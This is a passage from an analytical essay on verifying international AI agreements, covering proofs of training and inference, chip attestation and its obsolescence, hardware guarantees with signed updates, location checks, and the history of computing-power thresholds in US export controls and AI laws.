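The virtual machine would have precompiles for the floating-point formats that AI chips use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider a whole-number approximation acceptable for inference but not for training, where the auditor wants to know that the chips performed a specific series of operations. Training therefore has to be exactly repeatable, which they expect to slow it by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. The commitments would slow it by another 0.5 to 1.5 percent. Keeping the last 100 versions of a model with 405 billion weights would take 81 terabytes, a modest amount for a large cluster. These figures exclude the work of producing proofs when an auditor issues a challenge.

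Nobody has built the system. Its designers list thirteen open problems and think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until the middle of 2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. FlashProve gives their optimism some indirect support. The largest system in their comparison handled 13 billion weights, and five months later FlashProve handled 400 billion, though it still used the whole-number arithmetic that the designers want to replace.

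The proposal covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It leaves out mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and traffic between chips inside a server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose dense pre-training because it is the simplest case, because they consider pre-training the largest single block of training computation, and because every later version of a model descends from a pre-training run. But they acknowledge that leading models rely increasingly on mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning, and the two models they name as examples of the frontier, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are both mixtures of experts.

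They describe each omission as something that can be added later without a redesign. This is plausible for mixtures of experts, since FlashProve already proves routing decisions during inference. Reinforcement learning looks harder, because the developer cannot commit in advance to data that the model generates during training. The developer would have to commit to each batch of attempts as training proceeds and prove which version of the model produced it. If training keeps moving in this direction until 2029, the finished system's proofs could be sound but cover a shrinking share of the work.

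### Opening a sample of the calculation

Sampling can also make proofs of inference much faster to produce. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to the execution trace, the full record of intermediate numbers behind an answer. The provider then reveals only a few of these numbers, along randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. Producing such a proof takes milliseconds instead of minutes, although the proof is somewhat larger.

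A single check is also much weaker, because it can miss a false trace if the sampled paths don't include the false parts. The method therefore suits cases where auditors check many requests or where providers would face a penalty if caught. Its security depends on a statistical property of neural networks, namely that two models that behave differently also have clearly different traces. Anchuri and colleagues confirmed this for ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and for Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023. They also tried several ways of forging a trace, and the method detected all of them.

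Both models are dense and, by the standards of 2026, small and old. The property may well hold for newer architectures, but someone would have to measure it for each one. If it held less well, honest providers would still pass every check and forgers would pass more often, so nothing in the results would reveal the problem. FlashProve is safer in this respect because it fails outright on an unsupported model.

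Anchuri and colleagues propose another protocol, in which two competing servers run the same model. If their answers differ, the client repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation until it finds the first step on which the servers disagree, and then checks only that step. Finding that step in a computation of a trillion steps takes about 40 rounds. This approach should be easier to adapt to new architectures, but it fails if both servers cheat in the same way. It also requires the developer to give the model's weights to two independent operators.

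## Security hardware and the trouble of updating it

Cryptographic proofs take far more computing to produce than the answers they confirm. A chip can instead sign a report of what it ran, which takes very little extra computing, but the verifier then has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. The report stays useful only while somebody maintains the chip's security software and the services behind it.

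### How a chip proves what it is running

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps a program and its data separate from everything else on the computer, including software that the computer's owner controls. Attestation lets a distant party check what is running there:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key.
2. When a program loads into the protected environment, the chip calculates a hash of it, called a measurement.
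3. The chip signs a statement that contains the measurement and details of its own security software.
4. The distant party sends the statement to an attestation service, which confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip and that nobody has revoked it.
5. If the measurement matches a program that the distant party trusts, it can open an encrypted connection and send the program secret data.

Without the service, a fraudster could invent a key and sign anything with it.

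*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the company EQTY Lab applies this to AI training. Keys in the main processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software the machine first loads, and a temporary key signs any code or data it loads later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures.

As with Cankaya's network taps, a new architecture should not disrupt any of this, because a chip can hash any program. But the hash only identifies the program, so somebody still has to read a new training program, or write software to analyse it, before a verifier can tell whether a treaty allows it. The hardware also had limits when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025. Nvidia's version worked only within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

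### SGX from launch to retirement

Intel's trusted execution environment, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), has already been through most of its life cycle. According to Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs*, Intel introduced SGX in 2015, the same year Ultra HD Blu-ray discs appeared. The licence for playing these discs on a PC required hardware to protect the video. In October 2021, CyberLink, which makes the player PowerDVD, wrote that SGX was the only such protection available.

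Other industries relied on SGX too. *Rising to the Challenge*, by Intel vice president Anil Rao, lists cloud services from Microsoft, Alibaba and IBM. The University of California, San Francisco, used an SGX-based service to test medical algorithms on patient data from several organisations while keeping both the data and the algorithms private.

Researchers found many security flaws in SGX over the years, but the discs stopped playing on new PCs because Intel left SGX out of its 11th-generation Core processors and their successors. Intel confirms that those systems cannot play Ultra HD Blu-ray. Rao explained that the company had chosen other security technologies for consumer PCs and would keep SGX on its Xeon server processors. CyberLink suggested that customers who wanted to continue watching the discs keep their 7th- to 10th-generation processors and make sure that any operating system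 or Intel driver update still supported SGX.

The failure came from obsolescence, not from a break in the security. The licence required a kind of protection that only one product supplied, and the supplier withdrew it from PCs. The failure was at least easy to notice, because the player showed an error message.

Intel kept SGX on servers but ended its first attestation service. Under that service, each processor had a signing key that belonged to a group, and Intel checked that a signature came from a member of a valid group. The 3rd-generation Xeon Scalable processors used only a different signature method, so the old service could not check them. Intel limited access to the service's development version from 29 September 2024, according to its *End of Life Announcement*, and discontinued the whole service on 2 April 2025. It explained that many of the original products had passed the end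 of their servicing lifetimes and that newer ones supported only the replacement. Intel would no longer confirm that an older server was genuine if the server could use only the old method, even if its key was still secret and its software unchanged.

The replacement depends less on Intel because cloud companies can now run their own attestation services, though they still get certificates and lists of revoked keys from Intel, according to Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation*. The new system also needs maintenance. Intel gave users of two of its older interfaces until 30 April 2026 to switch, six months longer than originally planned, according to Scott_R_Intel in *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*.

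Attestation can also fail silently. Intel planned to let customers use it to require certain security updates on a machine, but postponed the plan after feedback from partners and faults on some products, aiming for April 2023 at the latest. Until then, a machine that lacked those updates could still pass attestation. Some elements, such as the processor's logic, are immutable, so software and firmware updates cannot fix every flaw.

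A treaty that relied on attestation would have to ensure that the attestation service lasted as long as the chips. For Chinese data centres with American chips, this would mean relying on an American company to keep confirming that the chips were genuine, though the company might have good commercial reasons to stop.

### Restrictions fixed at manufacture

Inference-only chips avoid this dependence because their physical design limits training. Nobody can remove the limit with a stolen key, and no government can secretly tighten it. Scher and Thiergart include these chips among the mechanisms whose development would have to start early.

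But nobody can correct the restriction either. If a new architecture needs an operation that the chip lacks, the model will run very slowly or not at all, and the operator will complain. A change in training methods is more dangerous. Inference-only chips could still generate the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning. Some experimental methods also train a model by making small random changes to its weights and keeping those that help, which requires only inference. If such a method became competitive, the chips would still meet their specification but would no longer prevent training, and the two states would have to replace them.

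### Rules that an authority can rewrite

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware whose restrictions can change. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, adds a small computer, called the guarantee processor, to an AI chip and surrounds both with a secure enclosure. Ideally the guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could observe all data and instructions going in or out. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

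States could use the device only to verify claims, such as claims about how many operations went into training a model, or also to enforce rules by stopping forbidden computations.

In the scheme Petrie and Aarne describe, each guarantee processor would keep a table of the operations that every chip has contributed to its data. When a chip sends data, the table goes with it, and the receiving processor keeps the higher of the two figures for each chip. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its own result back. With a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. The table lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

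This method does not depend on the model's architecture, but it may miss work that never leads to a message. In reinforcement learning, a chip might generate many attempts, discard them all and send nothing, so its operations would not enter the total. An update could presumably fix this by requiring every chip to report.

Other checks depend more on the architecture. A dense model performs the same operations on every input, so the operator can declare them in advance. In a mixture of experts, the operations depend on which experts process each token, and the guarantee processor has to check them as they happen. Petrie and Aarne estimate that recording them would produce about 10 kilobytes of data a second per chip. That is 1 GB a second for 100,000 chips and 10 GB a second for a million, too much for each device to store a complete copy, so the devices would have to divide the analysis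 among themselves.

An update can change what the guarantee processor does with its data, but cannot give it faster circuits or new connections. A device on the main data path has to keep up with the AI chip, so a faster generation of chips may need new guarantee hardware even if the rules stay the same. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that continually adapting verification to new technology may be slow and expensive, and hope that AI programming tools will reduce the cost.

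### How an update reaches the chip

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, proposes a basic procedure for changing enforced rules. The parties who must consent, called approvers, would probably be major states or groups of states. The manufacturer would store their public keys in each guarantee processor during assembly. An update would then go through these steps:

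1. The approvers agree on new rules, and each signs the new firmware, the low-level software that contains them.
2. The operator loads the firmware into the device, which does not need an internet connection.
3. The guarantee processor checks the signatures and installs the firmware only if every approver has signed. In an alternative design, a set number of signatures is enough.
4. The device raises a stored minimum version number that can never go down, so earlier firmware will no longer start.
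5. The update expires after a set period, for example three months. If the operator has not installed a newer one by then, the chip stops working.

The fourth step prevents an operator from returning to older rules only if somebody raises the minimum version number stored on the chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, points out that a release with a security flaw keeps its valid signature. It will run on any chip whose stored minimum is low enough, so verifiers also need attestation that each chip has raised its minimum.

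Petrie's own design, offline licensing, enforces renewal with a separate small file, the licence. Each licence names one chip, has a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, for example 10^15, which is about a week of continuous use on an H100. The chip accepts a licence only if its serial number is higher than the last one it used, and it stops when the cycles run out. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a licence could also specify the oldest firmware version that may run. An operator who ignored an update could then keep using the chip only until the current licence ran out.

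Licensing does not require the chip to distinguish training from inference, so a new kind of model should not affect it. In 2024, Petrie thought that manufacturers might add licensing to existing chips within a year through a firmware update. The chips would need to verify their firmware, block a return to older versions and have some protected memory. Nvidia's description suggests that the H100 meets all three requirements.

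The protected memory may be scarce. Petrie suggests recording used licences in fuses, which a chip can burn but never restore, and guesses that tens or hundreds might be spare. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last just under two years with weekly licences, or 25 years with quarterly ones. A chip with few spare fuses therefore couldn't renew its licence often over a long life.

Expiry makes outdated firmware easy to notice, because the chip stops instead of continuing to report compliance. However, it only requires the approvers to sign a renewal, not to update the rules. They could renew the same rules every three months while training methods changed.

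### When one state refuses to sign

If all approvers must sign, any one of them can block an update. The companion report considers several ways to handle this.

| When no new update arrives | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip locks | Work on these chips stops | One approver can extract concessions from the rest |
| Some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the old rules | Work continues as before | Some may secretly extend old rules after agreeing to stricter ones |
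| Chips revert to a permanent basic set of rules | Small-scale work continues, perhaps with some approved models | Early versions would be very hard to build, and flaws might be impossible to patch |
| Owners decide whether to update | Work continues as before | Owners can ignore stricter rules |

Locking every chip is the most dangerous arrangement if one state has secretly found a way around the lock. That state could refuse to sign, which would disable its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

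The basic proposal lets a majority extend the old rules. This prevents a shutdown, but it also keeps outdated rules in force for as long as the states disagree, and they may disagree most when AI is changing fast. New rules must also satisfy the approver who is least worried about the risk.

States could use extensions to cheat. Suppose three states agree on stricter rules, and two of them secretly sign an extension of the old rules for some of their own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer agreement exists. Attestation would expose chips still running the old firmware, unless their owner claimed they had been lost in transit. The hardware that holds each state's signing key might instead number everything it signs and refuse to sign conflicting versions, but the details need more research.

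### An update channel as a means of attack and control

Critics can object that an update channel creates a danger that inference-only chips do not have. Anyone who controls the channel can change the rules on a huge number of chips. An attacker might steal signing keys or persuade a manufacturer's employee to add a hidden weakness. A group of states with enough votes might slow a type of chip or model that one rival mainly uses, or force a leading developer to share its technology.

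FlexHEG's designers reply that several major states would have to approve every rule, so a single stolen key or hostile government would not be enough to impose one. They would put enforcement only in specialised AI chips, not in personal devices. They also argue that states that believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology will impose some form of oversight anyway, and that FlexHEG would make that oversight more private and more accountable to several countries.

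Requiring several signatures is a good defence, but it slows updates and so increases the risk that the rules become obsolete. The argument that oversight is coming anyway is less convincing, since it does not show that states should choose a form that can disable chips.

Using the devices only for verification avoids much of the problem. The owner could always refuse to prove a claim, and other states could decide for themselves what the refusal meant. Petrie and Aarne note that updates could then be voluntary, because each signed report would identify the rules the device had checked.

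The companion report also expects an agreement based on verification to be more stable. In its simple model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Breaking it first does not pay as long as

U × (1 − r) × p < 1,

where U is the value of winning an AI race, r is the risk that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the first violator's chance of winning if it does not. With U at 1.5 and r at 10 percent, the agreement holds while p is below about 74 percent. If the devices only verify, the other side can start racing as soon as it detects the violation. If they enforce rules, its chips remain restricted while the violator's are free, which raises p. The values are only assumptions, but the model shows why a flaw that unlocked thousands of chips at once would worry both sides.

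### How long AI chips stay in use

Firmware can be updated in months, but replacing chips takes years. Petrie and Aarne cite an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which suggests that a generation of AI chips remains useful for leading research for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold each year, it will fall about 20- to 70-fold in that time. An inference-only chip would have to remain unsuitable for training for that whole period. A FlexHEG could receive a dozen or so quarterly updates in the same period, if its hardware could support the new checks.

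Installing the hardware would also take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add built-in guarantee processors to all leading designs. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years if we include the time for older chips to lose their value. If manufacturers had begun when the estimate appeared in April 2025, the process would end between about the start of 2029 and early 2033. The devices would then have to check models that nobody could describe when engineers designed the hardware.

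Existing equipment could shorten the wait. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing or reprogramming the network interface controller, the component that connects an AI chip to the rest of a data centre. Some controllers already have programmable processors and encryption hardware. This approach could work with several types of AI chip, although attackers might find the controller easier to separate from the chip than a built-in device.

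### Checks on where a chip is

A location check does less than a FlexHEG, but a change of architecture does not affect it. In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long a signed reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer unless someone has extracted its key.

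Most of the interest in these checks comes from US efforts to stop chip smuggling. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the proposed Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export, possibly including periodic location checks. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

In October 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote it, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. *Tracking AI Chips* compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several ways for a chip to report its position, including GPS. It judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and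 ping-based verification currently met all four criteria.

They also simulated the cost of physical inspections and ping-based verification in more than 10 million scenarios. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification did. But Feldgoise said ping-based verification has serious limitations and recommended inspections as a supplement, particularly for following up suspicious results.

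Ping-based verification may not need new hardware. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded that a software-only version seemed feasible and relatively cheap in the near future. A government could therefore introduce it much sooner than a built-in guarantee processor.

Location checks can still become obsolete in other ways. They rely on the chip's signing key and on someone to confirm that the key is genuine, so a manufacturer could end them as Intel ended its first attestation service. Changes in training can also make a correct location less informative. With low-communication training, every chip could be where its owner declared it, and the verifier would still not know whether chips at different sites were working together.

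## Rules that measure computing power

Before anyone can check where a chip is or what it has run, the rules have to specify which chips and models they cover. Governments usually do this with a number, such as a computer's speed or the amount of computation in a training run, as a proxy for a danger that is hard to measure directly. New technology can change how well the number indicates the danger, even if officials still measure it correctly. The United States has set limits of this kind on computer exports since the early 1990s, so its export rules provide an unusually long record of how well such limits work as technology changes.

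### MTOPS and its limits

Before the 1990s only a few supercomputers existed, and American companies made almost all of them. The US government wanted to keep them from countries that might use them to design nuclear weapons, so it needed a way to rate how powerful a computer was. From August 1991 it used a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published a manual for exporters called *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance*. It says such a rating must be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as a single number.

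The formula started from the most operations a processor could perform in a second and gave less weight to operations on short numbers. For numbers of w bits, the weight was

L = 1/3 + w/96.

An operation on 64-bit numbers therefore counted in full, and one on 16-bit numbers counted half. A processor that completed a billion 64-bit operations a second scored 1,000 MTOPS. If a machine had several processors, the exporter combined their scores under further rules.

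In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS. From 1996 the limits depended on the buyer's country. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), traces the changes. The later rows of the table show the limits for the group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

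| Announced | A licence was necessary above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

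The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, and most of the increases came in the last three.

### Faster processors and cheap clusters

The limits rose because ordinary computers kept reaching them. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, above the limit the government had set for military buyers in 1996. Manufacturers expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, and the government chose a new limit just above that. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, roughly 30 to 60 times the level that had defined a high-performance computer in 1992.

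This kind of obsolescence is easy to notice, because companies complain when they need a licence to sell ordinary goods. But military work did not need more computing power just because shops sold faster computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a well-known anecdote that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS. Each time the government raised the limit, it removed the licence requirement from machines that were still just as useful for weapons design.

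The rules also failed because they applied only to single machines, and engineers had learned to link many cheap computers into clusters that worked on one problem together. Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the licence limit was 28,000. GAO quoted a warning from an analysis by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". A buyer could obtain two and a half times the controlled level of computing power without any exporter breaking a rule or any official seeing a suspicious sale.

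A Defense Department analysis concluded in October 2001 that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a vendor's software people had to schedule hundreds of separate problems by hand. MTOPS could not capture the difference between clusters and single machines because it ignored how fast a computer fetched data from memory and how fast its parts could communicate. Participants in a 1997 government meeting had found that the real performance of delivered systems varied by a factor of two from their MTOPS scores, and they expected the gap to grow.

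The next increase was based on a forecast that proved wrong. In December 2001 the President told Congress that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would score close to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten for its report *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making one. Some of the others had no plans to, because there was little software or demand for such powerful servers. The forecast had come from industry, which had asked for the higher limit. In 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above the old limit, and approved all but one.

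Defense officials told GAO that the figure of 190,000 was based on the market and on what the government thought it could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below that level met 98 percent of the Defense Department's own military computing needs. By then the limit reflected what was on sale and was a very poor measure of danger.

GAO's two reports are slightly at odds. In 2000 it called the controls ineffective because countries could build clusters, but in 2002 it objected that a higher limit would let them buy machines they had struggled to build. The State Department replied that clusters had made effective control impossible anyway. Still, an imperfect control can delay an adversary, and GAO had a good case that nobody had estimated the length of that delay before giving up the control.

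### A formula that left clusters out

A 1995 study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments called MTOPS a poor benchmark, but the government did not replace it until April 2006. In the meantime, experts suggested counting processors instead, or adding memory and connection speeds to the formula. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), all the alternatives raised problems of definition or required even more of the manufacturers' confidential data.

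The old formula had inflated the scores of ordinary chips, because manufacturers had added instructions for sound and video that process many short numbers at once. Suppose a processor can perform either two 64-bit operations or eight 16-bit operations in each cycle. At a billion cycles a second, it scores 2,000 MTOPS for the 64-bit operations and 4,000 for the 16-bit ones, although the 16-bit operations are of little use for simulating a nuclear explosion. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that including short numbers could overstate a computer's scientific ability by as much as a factor of two.

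The new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ.

Here R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations a second. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the new limit was 0.75 WT.

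The exporters' manual uses the example of a common processor of the time, which completed two operations in each of 2.6 billion cycles a second. One processor scores 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT. A Cray XT3 with 1,024 single-processor chips of this speed scores about 1.6 WT and needs a licence. Four such processors in an ordinary server score 0.00624 WT. A cluster of any number of these servers connected with ordinary Ethernet cables still scores 0.00624 WT, because exporters following the manual rate only the cluster's fastest server.

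So a cluster of 256 of these servers, with 1,024 processors, had 1/256 of the Cray's score. The Cray's special network made it faster on many problems, but not nearly 256 times faster. The government had decided that it could not control clusters, and it had not found a way to measure them. It chose the limit of 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary parts were already among the world's 500 fastest computers. This restored some meaning to the number, because a machine above the limit was now at least rare.

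The switch also exposed outdated figures. A clause on processing licence applications made an exception for computers of 500 MTOPS or less. Officials wrote it when national security controls began at 260 MTOPS, so it covered machines between the two figures. In 1998 officials raised the starting point for those controls to 2,000 MTOPS, so the exception no longer covered any computers. The Bureau admitted in 2006 that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" the clause as they raised the main limit. One of the anti-terrorism controls still began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s.

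### Scoring AI chips

Under the 2006 formula, a processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, however fast it is at anything else. This suited weapons simulations, but neural networks tolerate much less precision, and developers train them mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Officials had removed operations on such short numbers from the formula as a distortion, so a chip designed only for AI could be extremely powerful and still score zero.

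In October 2022 the US government introduced separate controls on AI chips bound for China. It scored a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scored

312 × 16 = 4,992,

just over the limit of 4,800. A chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more before the control applied. The A100's links ran at exactly that speed.

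Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the A100's processing speed but links of 400 GB/s. It did the same with its next generation. The H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but was still legal because its links also ran at 400 GB/s. That link speed was ample for training, and it is over three million times the 1 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart would allow a whole pod. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Customs officers could have checked every shipment and would have found only permitted chips.

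The replacement took effect in November 2023. It dropped link speed and kept the limit of 4,800 on the processing score, now called total processing performance. It also added a measure called performance density, which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest controls applied to chips that scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92.

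Density addresses the weakness that clusters had exposed in MTOPS. Suppose a manufacturer cuts the A100's design into three smaller chips. Each scores 1,664, well under 4,800, but has a third of the area, so its density remains about 6.0 and the control still applies. If the design is cut into four, each chip scores 1,248 and escapes the control. The buyer has to connect four times as many chips, which costs money and wastes some of their speed.

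Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay within the new limits. A lower tier of controls began at a score of 2,400 for chips above a modest density, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more. The H20's score of 2,368 was just below the first threshold, and its density of about 2.9 was too low for the second to apply. It also had faster memory than the H100, and memory speed largely determines how fast a chip can generate text. As reasoning models began generating far more text, the H20 became more valuable without any change in its score. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China.

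The most recent limits in the record come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now review applications for China case by case, rather than presuming refusal, if the chip scores less than 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 GB/s. The rule lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so the new limit is just above the score of a product already on the market, as the limit of 28,000 MTOPS was in 2000.

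The Bureau of Industry and Security attached conditions that do not depend on the score. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' speed, memory and links. The Chinese buyer must screen the customers who use the chips remotely. The laboratory test improves verification, but it can confirm only that a chip has the stated score, not that the score still indicates what the chip is good for.

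New number formats may again change how much useful work a given score represents. A chip that scores 4,800 can do up to 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or up to 1,200 trillion 4-bit operations. If developers learned to train models well with 4-bit numbers, a chip at the limit would do four times as many useful operations as one with the same score working with 16-bit numbers.

### Counting the operations in a training run

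Laws on AI models measure the training run instead of the chip. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of such a model has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Several later American measures kept that figure.

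| Measure | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | Obligations have applied since August 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the US government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 operations | A licence to export the weights of closed models | The government stopped enforcing it in May 2025 |
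| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency duties and incident reports | Took effect in January 2026 |

The Bureau issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, mainly to extend chip controls worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that the Bureau began to rescind the rule four months later and told its officials not to enforce it.

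Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can estimate the total:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters here are the model's weights. Of the six operations, two belong to the forward pass and four to the backward pass. For a model of 405 billion weights, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25.

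That is more than three times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about a third of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the weights that process each token. A thousand H100s would need about nine and a half months to reach the European threshold and almost eight years to reach the American one, so either threshold applies only to companies with large clusters.

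### What the total leaves out

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why lawmakers found this number attractive. While developers improved models mainly by enlarging pre-training, researchers could roughly predict a model's performance from the computation and data that went into it. Regulators could watch the few companies that could afford large runs and leave everybody else alone. Caputo argues that the number loses its value if progress comes from elsewhere. He relied partly on press reports that companies were disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs, and acknowledged that others disputed those reports. His argument about other sources of progress does not depend on them.

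Reinforcement learning makes the total ambiguous. Suppose a developer trains a model of 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. In reinforcement learning, the model then generates 4 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer updates the weights using the best quarter of them. The updates take another 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 9.6 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. Generating the attempts takes 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per weight per token. If that counts too, the total is 10.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

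The Act seems to cover such work without regulators having to stretch the phrase about computation "used for training" as far as Caputo thought. Its preamble says that the total includes methods intended to improve a model before its release, and it mentions synthetic data and fine-tuning. California's law explicitly names reinforcement learning. An inspector would still need records of every attempt, including the discarded ones, because the finished model and its training data do not show how much the developer discarded.

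Longer reasoning is a harder problem because it happens after training. The model in this example uses about 10^14 FLOP to answer a question in 500 tokens. If it reasons for 50,000 tokens first, it uses about 10^16 and may do much better on difficult problems. Its training total stays the same, so the company, or any customer with enough money, can increase what the model can do without approaching a threshold. The order that Trump revoked partly addressed this by also covering data centres above a certain capacity, whatever they were running.

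The computation needed to train a model to a given ability has also fallen. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls threefold a year. At that rate, it fell about 13-fold between August 2024, when the AI Act became law, and December 2026. Matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP in August 2024 would now take less than 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was an early example. It was among the strongest reasoning models of its day, and its training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

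Using models has also become much cheaper, so more customers can soon afford long reasoning that was expensive at first. This further weakens the connection between the computing power used to train a model and what people can do with it.

As companies build larger clusters, a growing number of unremarkable models exceed a fixed threshold, and their developers complain. At the same time, better methods let a growing number of capable models fall below it, which gives nobody a reason to complain. The history of MTOPS suggests that a government will hear about the first problem and not the second, since every revision of that limit between 1994 and 2002 raised it.

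### The defence of a rough filter

Defenders of training thresholds can accept nearly all of this. On their view, a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and what happens next can depend on tests of the models themselves. A developer can estimate the computing power a model will need before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. That figure is also much harder to dispute than a judgement of how dangerous the model is, and using a threshold spares small companies the cost of proving that they are harmless.

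The EU's law provides, in principle, a way to correct for models that its computing threshold wrongly includes or misses. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can present evidence that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach justify it.

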